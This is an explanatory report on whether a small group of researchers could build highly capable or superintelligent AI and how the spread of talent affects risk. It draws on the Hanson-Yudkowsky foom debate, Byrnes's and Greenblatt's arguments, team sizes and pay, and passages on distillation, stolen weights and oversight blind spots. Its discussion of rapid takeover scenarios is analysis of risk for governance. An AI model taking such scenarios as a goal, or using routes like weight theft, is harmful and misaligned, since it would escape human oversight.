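# Whether a small group of exceptional researchers could build highly capable AI, and how the spread of such talent affects risk

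## The question and the terms it needs

Highly capable AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about what sort of organisation can succeed. Some think a few ideas are missing and that a handful of very able people could find them. Others think the obstacle is scale, so only a company with enormous computing power and a large staff has a realistic chance. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over a version of this in 2008. The answer matters for safety because it affects how many groups would have to be careful and whether a government could keep track of them all.

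In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives rough numbers for how a small group could build highly capable AI. He thinks that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that a better kind, closer to how the human brain learns, has yet to be discovered. With that algorithm, he guesses, roughly one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. At the top of that range, ten people would need three years. Byrnes acknowledges that he is guessing, and his estimate excludes the work of making the new algorithm impressive in the first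 place, which he expects to be most of the job.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 twenty-one months earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) cites the company's share prospectus as showing that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which is about $49 million a day. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. OpenAI had 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000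 by end-2026*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The headcounts include people who sell and support products, and the computing bill covers running Claude for paying customers as well as training it. The figures also describe the organisations now doing the work, which may be much larger than the smallest one that could do it. Still, adjusting for these differences would not close the gap between these organisations and a small group. If a small group means up to about fifty researchers and engineers working together, excluding suppliers and AI agents, then Anthropic has a hundred times as many people.

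*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) takes a middle position. It contrasts "Big Compute", the familiar arrangement of a few visible companies and expensive data centres, with "Proliferation", in which models are smaller, cheaper and harder to detect. Kembery expects small developers mostly to use today's methods after those methods have become cheap, and to reach capabilities somewhat below the best. Byrnes's scenario requires a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI, which he expects to overtake everything else. Evidence for one of these views can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

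### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength given by a number called a weight. During training, the model makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage, and the training program compares it with the true answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the people or data that produced it. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download this file.

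The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of building a model. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. It takes less computing but a lot of skilled labour.

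Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of compute for a current frontier run (one that trains a model among the most capable of its day) at about $500 million. Developers also use compute to test ideas, most of which fail, and the same report says that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. An estimate of what a small group would need to spend will therefore be too low if it counts only the final run.

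Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms (the methods and ideas), and people who can put all of this together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the concept of complementarity to analyze how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If researchers and experimental compute are strong complements, a brilliant team with few chips soon has more ideas than it can test, and adding talent only adds to the untested ideas. If they are closer to substitutes, a good enough researcher can see which ideas will fail without running them. Much of the disagreement over small groups is about which of these is closer to the truth, even among people who agree on every number above.

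Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Kembery cites a well-known measurement by Brown and Hernandez: between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program, fell by a factor of 44. To put better methods and more chips on one scale, economists and forecasters use a quantity called effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, explains it as a count of operations adjusted for the fact that each operation achieves more as algorithms improve. In its simplest form:

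effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the algorithms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the operations used for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and growth in efficiency at two- to sixfold. Together, these give the frontier 10 to 30 times more effective compute each year. A small group on a flat budget that reads all the published papers gets only the efficiency gain (setting aside cheaper chips). It therefore reaches any fixed level of capability eventually, but falls behind the leaders by another factor of five in effective compute every year. To get there first, the group would need a method that the large companies lack, or one that makes their extra chips nearly useless. Byrnes expects the latter, saying that today's curves relating compute to performance will not apply to the next paradigm.

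Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so some of it never gets into papers. Examples include recognising early that a month-long training run is going wrong and knowing which published trick stops working on a larger model. An engineer who has this knowledge can use it at their next employer, but even a careful reader of the literature may have to repeat the expensive mistakes that produced it.

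The inputs therefore spread in very different ways. Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical goods that can be counted, tracked and withheld, and that a few suppliers dominate their production. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and the owner keeps the original. Tacit knowledge falls between the two, since it travels with people and they can teach it, though slowly.

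### Three claims about small groups

The claim that a small group "could build" highly capable AI may mean that the group could find the missing ideas before anyone else, build a frontier system from its own resources, or copy or take over what others have built. This report calls these the finding, building and copying claims. Writers on both sides switch between them, but any one can be true while the other two are false.

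A group can find the decisive idea behind an AI system without being able to build or copy the system. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) described universities that had trained scientists but lacked the compute and large datasets of technology firms. A group in this position might work out the idea, demonstrate it on a toy model and publish it. If the idea needs an enormous training run, the group could not build the system itself. A large company could pay for the run and then guard the result closely, which would keep the group from copying it.

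A group can build a highly capable system without discovering the method or having a model to copy. For example, a large company might discover a method that needs very little compute and publish it without giving anyone access to the model. Fifty engineers elsewhere could then read the paper and train an equally good system on rented chips. Byrnes expects something like this once his new paradigm is public, with tens of thousands of actors around the world able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

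Developers already routinely copy models through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. They needed so few because they were fine-tuning a model that somebody had already trained at far greater cost. Distillation also needs a teacher, so by itself it cannot take anyone past the state of the art. A group that depends on it may still come close to the leaders year after year without a new idea or a large training run of its own. Demand for distillation seems to be substantial. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks they probably include AI developers who train on Claude's answers. Stealing a model's weights would copy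 it more completely and require no training.

The finding claim depends on how many ideas are missing and how much researchers differ in ability. The building claim depends mainly on the price of compute and the amount of labour needed, and the copying claim on what leading developers publish, sell or fail to protect. The claims also imply different dangers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that outsiders can probably see a good deal of frontier AI development at present, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they add that "this situation could change". If the building claim is true, outsiders will see less, and a dangerous system might appear where nobody was looking. If only the copying claim is true, a large and fairly visible company will build the original first, so everyone else will have some warning of what the copies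 will be able to do. The amount of warning depends on how quickly the copies follow, which could be within days if the weights are stolen.

### Three things "more talent" can mean

The phrase "more AI talent" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that more exceptionally able people exist, or at least work on AI, because universities train more of them or the field attracts people who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance. This meaning matters mostly for the finding claim. If discoveries depend on rare individuals, having more of them raises the odds that one working outside the large companies makes a discovery first. But this kind of growth is slow, and more able people need not mean more able groups. Ahmed and Wahed reported that scarcity had already pushed some scientists' pay into the millions of dollars a year, and an employer that can pay that much may hire the newcomers too.

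Another meaning is that existing experts change employers. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), which eventually added a frontier developer without the move itself adding any experts. Moves don't always have this effect. Haranas's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) lists a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs and went to OpenAI. That move carried know-how between two large companies but created no new group. When large firms buy startups mainly for their staff, as they had done dozens of times by 2020 according to Ahmed and Wahed, the number of independent groups falls. Risk depends on how many separate organisations end up able to decide for themselves whether to build something dangerous. Experts can change employers quickly, and securing model weights doesn't stop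 them from taking their tacit knowledge with them.

The last meaning is that tools lift ordinary people to expert level. The evidence offered for this often shows only that tools help experts. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) also relays the company's statement that staff with several AI agents can take on work that would traditionally need larger teams. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and companies write prospectuses to sell shares. Even taken at face value, these figures describe productivity gains among people who were already experts. They support the claim that a small group could build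 highly capable AI, because fifty such people might do the work of several hundred, but they are weak evidence of what a novice could do.

The evidence is thinner for novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That falls well short of showing that the models would help, and building a weapon is a different task from building an AI. But if tools did have this effect, the risk would be of a different kind. An expert has normally spent years among teachers, colleagues and employers, any of whom might notice hostile intentions or decline to help. A novice with a good enough tool could do without these people. The company running the tool can watch for misuse and cut off users as long as the model stays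 on its own computers, but it can do neither with an open-weight model, and it cannot recall the copies.

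## The argument that a few ideas would be enough

A small group has its best chance of building highly capable AI if the obstacle is a missing idea. A company with a hundred times the staff can run far more experiments, but it may not be a hundred times more likely to have the right idea. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI could arrive this way. Hanson disagreed, and both sides still use versions of their arguments.

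### The debate of 2008 and 2011

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from late 2008 and the transcript of their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself so fast that it far surpasses everything else. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a programming team much like those already attempting general AI has some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and after a while in its basement produces an AI that can reprogram itself. Each improvement then makes the AI better at finding the next one.

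Hanson thought that insights were only a small part of what makes a tool work. In 2008 he imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its own tools to build better ones, again and again, until it emerges able to dominate most industries. He compared it to a real group that had tried something similar, Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have changed this. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders". Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools did too little to make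 his own team better at inventing.

Hanson also listed conditions under which the winner of a technological race pulls far ahead. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few big choices instead of many small ones. Leaks shrink the lead, because competitors copy whatever is best. The basement team therefore needs the remaining problem to be lumpy and must keep its solution secret long enough to use it.

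By 2011 the two men were arguing about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson distinguished architecture (the basic design that lets a system learn) from content (the knowledge, routines and strategies it has picked up). He thought content mattered far more, and compared a mind to New York. A planner could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in the people already doing specific things there. Similarly, he argued, an AI in a basement would start far behind a civilisation that had been accumulating content for thousands of years.

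Yudkowsky answered that the brain's design must be simpler than Windows Vista, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it junk by his account, and has some 30,000 genes for the whole body. He took Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight, considered what cognitive scientists already understood, and guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights. Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He admitted that this was mostly intuition. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people and know some things people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, yet they don't outperform people in any science. He took this to show that a small difference in architecture had outweighed millions of years of content. Hanson replied that if somebody improved the architecture of a few humans and left them alone in a forest, everyone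 else would still outcompete them.

Language models have since partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could convey much of what is in a modern language model. Most of the model's ability comes from the human text it learns from, which is content in Hanson's sense. But Hanson admired Cyc, a project led by Doug Lenat in which people entered knowledge by hand, whereas today's developers download it. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that similarly took whatever content it needed from the internet. A small group can also download content, so having accumulated little of its own is less of a handicap than Hanson supposed.

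The debate left open whether only one group would succeed. Yudkowsky observed that a laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and the brain at about 200, and that an AI thinking like a person but a million times faster would experience a year in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that lots of people have fast computers in their basements, so the winning group would need something the others lacked. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a separate question. If only a few ideas are missing, a small group can find them more easily, but so can other small groups, and a rival who hears about the ideas needs to copy little else. The argument therefore supports the claim that some small group could build such an AI better than the claim that only one group would have it. Hanson gave the scenario a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it.

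### Byrnes's version, and whether the brain is simple

Steven Byrnes defended much of the basement scenario in 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, but he doesn't think that the AI has to improve itself. The right learning algorithm would be enough. His argument has three premises:

- The human brain is proof that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence.
- Language models lack this algorithm, and further training or tooling won't supply it.
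- Once somebody has the algorithm doing anything impressive, getting to superintelligence will take very little extra work.

The conclusion needs all three, and each has drawn objections, many of them in the long discussion beneath the post.

The evidence for a simple algorithm comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Byrnes describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats across about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. For readers who doubt this, he offers a second argument, close to one Yudkowsky made in 2011. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Dozens of theories of the cortex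 compete, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. Byrnes therefore concludes that researchers have yet to discover at least one very powerful learning algorithm.

A short recipe can still be very hard to guess, and the brain's may not be that short. Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, each difficult to work out. The genome could easily encode that many. Evolution works in small steps, each of which must be useful when it appears. If the brain evolved this way, researchers who had found five of the 20 innovations should already have something worth using, and their competitors would have time to notice.

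Twenty innovations is close to Yudkowsky's ten. The disagreement is over what a partial set can do. A commenter on Byrnes's side compared the problem to copying a steam engine by taking one apart. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly argues that language models already do so much that a half-finished brain-like AI would look unimpressive beside them, and that by the time it did something they could not, its developers would be nearly done.

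Other commenters doubted that the algorithm is still missing. One thought that the cortex and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, do roughly the same thing, which is to build a predictive model of the world. Another quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If these commenters are right, the simple algorithm exists but everyone already has it. The remaining step might be to add parts to a language model that are based on other parts of the brain, and the companies with the best language models would be well placed to do that.

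### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes associates Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, with the objection that if a much better method existed, someone would probably have found it by now. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that it usually takes a lot of work to make a technology valuable, and that when the rewards are large, many people are already doing that work. On this view, the Wright brothers could get ahead because a primitive aeroplane was worth so little that hardly anyone else was trying to build one. By the time aircraft mattered economically, there was an industry. AI already has an industry, and the longer its researchers search, the less likely they are to have missed something that would take little work and be enormously useful.

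Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare. His examples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcase wheels and baseball bats are weak precedents, since nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. The chain reaction is a better one, but physicists found it soon after they understood the physics. Byrnes anticipates this point and replies that if ignorance of nuclear physics once held back the bomb, ignorance of something else may be holding back the next kind of AI.

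Byrnes has a stronger comparison in mathematics. Mathematicians have failed for well over a century to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, even though a proof would bring lasting fame and now a $1 million prize. The proof could still be short, since many proofs look elegant once found. He also cites Pearl's simple framework for cause and effect, which came after decades of confusion among researchers and which Yudkowsky had used as his unit of insight. If ten such ideas were missing and each took decades, "only ten" would be no reason to expect them soon. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away.

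The strength of Christiano's objection also depends on which approaches people have explored. AI companies spend most of their money on language models, and Byrnes expects any rival approach to struggle for attention and funding until it can do something that language models can't. Other approaches may therefore have received fairly little study, though this is changing, since several neolabs (the press's name for new research-first AI companies) are now pursuing them. But neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and by Byrnes's own account they have not succeeded. That failure is equally consistent with a simple algorithm that is hard to see and with a complicated one.

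### Language models as the rival route

Byrnes writes that he won't argue for his second premise, that language models will never reach that level, and that we will probably find out soon. His 2025 example of what language models couldn't do was to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his prediction also covers future language models, including ones with more training and better tools.

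Byrnes expects language models to hit a ceiling because, in his account, they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to what people already know and not much beyond. A person who doesn't understand a remark asks what it means, whereas a model in training learns to produce the same remark. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but Byrnes doesn't think a language model trained on no grammatical text would do that.

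However, developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Post-training that rewards correct answers can in principle teach a model things that nobody has written down. Greenblatt put the chance that language models were the key paradigm at about 65%, if AI able to do all AI research arrives before 2035. He gave around a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaled-up language models, and described both numbers as poorly considered. The gap between them leaves room for language models to automate most research before something else, perhaps found by AI agents, takes over. Byrnes doubts that AI agents will make that discovery. But if they do, the companies that own the best agents will have a head start, and the small group will lose the advantage that a missing idea was supposed to give it.

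The two approaches might also merge. Greenblatt expects developers to combine early, inefficient versions of a brain-like method with language models, because that would give useful results sooner. Progress would then be smoother, and the owners of large models would be involved from the start. Byrnes thinks that mixing in imitation would do harm. He argues that a module that made Alice repeat whatever Bob said would not help her understand him. Greenblatt replies that people do learn a lot from one another, whatever the process is called, and that developers only need to find some use for human data.

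Byrnes compared language models to the older programs that played the board game Go respectably, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo, which beat the champions. Greenblatt pointed out that the analogy better fits a different scenario, in which language models do a large share of human work before anything replaces them, and their replacement comes over a year or two with vast computing resources. AlphaGo also came from a well-funded laboratory inside Google.

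### How much work would remain

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. People who expect language models to get there would give a much larger figure. He contrasts his guess with the millions of person-years that he reads in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and so do most of that work themselves. His figure is at least 30,000 times smaller, so this premise does more than any other to make the project feasible for ten or twenty people.

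Byrnes thinks most AI researchers are so used to today's systems that they expect to prepare an AI for each job. When a company wants a language model to run a restaurant, he expects engineers to collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or to build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and those who want to run a restaurant work out how without such preparation. Byrnes thinks an AI with the right algorithm would do the same, so its builders wouldn't have to supply the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought every tool needs. Greenblatt replied that people also go to school and devise ways to train themselves. If AIs can do their own preparation quickly and cheaply, he doesn't think it matters much what the preparation looks like.

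Byrnes compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Greenblatt tried to quantify this by measuring skill in standard deviations, which show how far a player is from the middle of the human range. He estimated that each tenfold increase in compute had improved the program by about 2 to 4 standard deviations. A skilled player is perhaps 2 above the median, and he put "strongly superhuman" at 7.5. The program therefore had to gain 5.5 standard deviations, which he calculated would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

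That factor is small if training starts on a single gaming graphics card, as Byrnes guesses, because a small group could rent 300 of them, but it is prohibitive if training starts in a data centre. Greenblatt also expects AI in general to gain more slowly, at about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute once systems match the best humans. At that rate, the same gain would need nearly 40,000 times the compute. Byrnes's estimate counts labour, not chips, so this doesn't contradict it directly, but a group that needs a great deal of hardware could not operate on a small scale, even if it needs little labour.

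Greenblatt and Byrnes both accept that an early version of the algorithm would be worse than a later one. Greenblatt thinks the first useful version would probably need perhaps a thousand times more compute than a human lifetime of learning, and that closing the gap would take considerable time. He therefore expects somebody with a large cluster to have a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes doubts that progress would be so slow. He can't think of a bottleneck that would leave the system impressive but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers did get stuck, he argues, they could look up the answer in the roughly 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have already published on the brain's details, which would make sense once the main principle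 was clear.

The history of language models seems to be evidence against Byrnes's view, since researchers had the transformer in 2017 and have been improving on it ever since. In a note added in July 2026, he says he thinks people exaggerate the long series of small algorithmic improvements in language models, and that the real ones mostly concern the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies keep many of their methods secret. He also notes that the five years from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 included building enormous data centres and training a large pool of specialists, neither of which he expects the next paradigm to need.

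His 30 person-years leave out the work of making the new method impressive. He thinks researchers are doing this work now, by experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. The small group that finished the job would be building on the work of many earlier contributors outside the group. Hanson's large community of tool builders would still have existed, but it would have done its part earlier and for free.

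### How large the teams have been

Past advances are a rough check on this argument. AlexNet led much of the field to take neural networks seriously in 2012. The transformer followed in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT series then showed how capable models built on that design could be. The table lists how many people were credited on each advance and the size of the organisation around them.

| System | Year | People credited | Organisation and approximate staff |
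|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 authors | A university research group in Toronto |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 authors | Mostly Google, with tens of thousands of employees |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 authors | OpenAI: 30 by one recollection, probably nearer 100 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 authors | OpenAI: 60 by the same recollection, probably over 100 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 290 contributors | OpenAI: several hundred |

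The recollection comes from a 2022 exchange in which Christiano wrote that AI projects were now billion-dollar affairs and that giant projects increasingly produced the important results. He said the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate. A commenter suggested that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. The commenter suspected that nine of those 30 could have made 80% as much progress as the whole group. He thought that he and eight other smart people could build a cutting-edge system in a year or two, at a training cost of about $10 million.

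Christiano conceded that few people had built the earlier models. He estimated well under ten for GPT-2 and probably fewer than ten for GPT-3, depending on how one counts the shared infrastructure. But neither system was close to taking over the world, and later projects were larger. He said that many laboratories had roughly equally good methods and differed mainly in how much they were willing to spend. He predicted that over the next five years teams and computing budgets would keep growing while cleverness contributed less and less. Ten months later another commenter counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors. The first commenter called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had become less confident, though he still expected many small groups to stay within a year of the leaders.

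Author counts can overstate or understate the effort behind a project. An author may have spent three years on it or three weeks. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 credits people in areas such as legal work and product management, whom research papers normally leave out or mention only in the acknowledgements, so the jump from 31 to 290 overstates the growth in research staff. AlexNet had three authors, who trained it on two gaming graphics cards, but they used more than a million labelled photographs that another research group had assembled with the help of thousands of online workers. They also depended on chips and software from Nvidia, and on decades of earlier work on neural networks. The researchers who developed the transformer could use Google's computers and its engineers' tools.

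Even with these corrections, the small numbers belong to the advances that were mostly ideas, and the large one to a product of scale. This supports the finding claim, but it supports the building claim much less, because neither AlexNet nor the transformer was close to being a highly capable system. Both ideas were public within months, and larger organisations did most of the building. Byrnes's scenario requires a break from this pattern, which he expects because of his third premise.

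### Whether the prediction has failed

Byrnes at first wrote that Christiano treated Yudkowsky's small-group view as a failed prediction. A reader objected that, of the two predictions Christiano had mentioned together, only Yudkowsky's guess that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson had failed. Byrnes then changed his wording to say that Christiano cites the small-group view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement and expertise. In the exchange about OpenAI, Christiano himself had called the prediction unsettled, though he added that the likely outcome was clear.

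The question is still unsettled, because Yudkowsky's claim concerns the system that finally outruns everything else, and nobody has built one. Large companies could lead for twenty years and then lose to a small group working in a basement. But this basement view can lose credibility without being refuted. People who expected gradual progress predicted massive investment in AI along the way, and it came. People who held the basement view made almost no prediction about investment, and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to have much economic effect beforehand. Greenblatt thinks the investment should therefore shift the odds by about two to one towards gradual progress. Someone who had given the basement view even odds should now give it one chance in three, and someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure. This small change may be why the two camps have moved so little.

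Greenblatt himself gives the scenario a probability of about 3%. He defines it narrowly, as a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. A team of forty that found the decisive algorithm, rented a few hundred chips and took a year would not count towards the 3%. He gives a probability of about 10% to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress at some point before AI can fully automate AI research, and he thinks people in AI safety underrate this possibility.

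## How much of AI progress depends on a few individuals

If about ten ideas are missing, as Yudkowsky guessed in 2011, a small group still needs somebody who can find them. Its chances depend on how much researchers differ in productivity. If the best are a hundred times as productive as the average, twenty of them could match a laboratory of two thousand average researchers. If they are only twice as productive, those twenty would do the work of forty, and a large company could easily replace them.

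### Who thinks a few people are enough

In August 2025 a CNBC interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, what the researchers receiving enormous pay offers knew that others didn't. Altman answered that companies were betting that "a handful of algorithmic ideas" were left before superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could "figure them out" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But he doubted that so few people were capable. He thought OpenAI could probably find many thousands of them, and that tens or hundreds of thousands existed in the world, while some companies chased "a few shiny names". Meta was recruiting his staff at the time, so he had a reason to play down the value of the people it wanted.

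Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has taken a firmer position. He told investors in July 2025 that hundreds or thousands of people can divide up the work of improving Instagram, but that research on superintelligence needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads, according to 이's Korean newspaper report on the hiring contest, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*.

The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying on the podcast No Priors in June 2026 that "a very strong group of a dozen or a couple dozen people" can make real progress. However, he was talking about Biohub, the non-profit medical research organisation he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Earlier in the same episode, Zuckerberg, Chan and Rives's *Biohub* (2026), he had explained that models of biology are smaller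 than language models because there is less data to train them on. His remark is therefore weak evidence about what it takes to build highly capable AI.

A recruiter quoted by 이 thinks that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can develop a large foundation model and put it into use. The recruiter was counting people who have already done this work at a company such as OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind, while Altman was counting people who could do it, so they may both be right even though their estimates seem to conflict. If they are, experience is scarcer than ability, and a small group with no famous members could still succeed if it had time to learn.

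### What companies have offered

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay above that. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) compares the responses. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making such offers and called the sums fairly cheap next to the value a company creates. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of payment. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta that summer, also said he had not received one. Very large offers existed, but the $100 million signing bonus is still disputed.

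Press reports mention even larger sums, including one offer of more than $1 billion. Meta is said to have promised more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who led the team behind Apple's AI models. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its superintelligence laboratory. In 2026 there were also rumours of high pay for people with no track record. 宁 repeats a headhunter's claim that the most sought-after new PhDs in China could earn 8 to 9 million yuan (more than $1 million) a year, but warns that no company has confirmed it.

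Money has not reliably kept researchers from leaving. By one count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, and their median time at the company was 0.8 years. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists among the arrivals Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for his work at Google on predicting protein structures. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned colleagues that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission.

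### Why pay is a poor measure of ability

Buyers could make offers of this size without thinking that some researchers are a hundred times better than others. *The Economics of Superstars* (Rosen, 1981) showed how small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in income. This superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that customers are unwilling to accept a larger amount of slightly worse work instead. Recorded music meets both conditions, because a singer can serve millions of listeners with no extra effort, and two adequate concerts don't make up for missing a great one. Plumbing fails the first, because a plumber can mend only one sink at a time.

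*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, applies this reasoning to AI. ChatGPT has almost a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all those users at once. Frontier developers are also short of compute, which limits how many ideas they can test, and many good researchers may not replace one who knows which tests are worth running. Epoch AI estimates that researchers' pay ranges from around $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a star, about 600 times as much.

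In its example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets useful insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with the same two insights.

Suppose, for illustration, that each insight is worth $100 million to the company, and that very good researchers are easy to find for $1 million a year. A very good researcher finds two insights, which leaves the company with $199 million after salary. The star finds three, worth $300 million, so the company does better with the star at any salary below $101 million. If a rival is also bidding, the star's pay may rise close to that limit. The star would then earn about 100 times as much as the very good researcher for finding 1.5 times as many insights.

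Competition can widen the gap further. A company whose model is slightly better than everyone else's can charge high prices until the others catch up, so even a small lead may be worth a lot of money. Epoch AI adds that companies which believe they are racing to automate much of human labour will pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. 宁 thinks that companies also base pay on what they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. On this account, companies pay the premium for work on the current bottleneck, and it will disappear when the bottleneck moves, even if the researcher is as good as ever.

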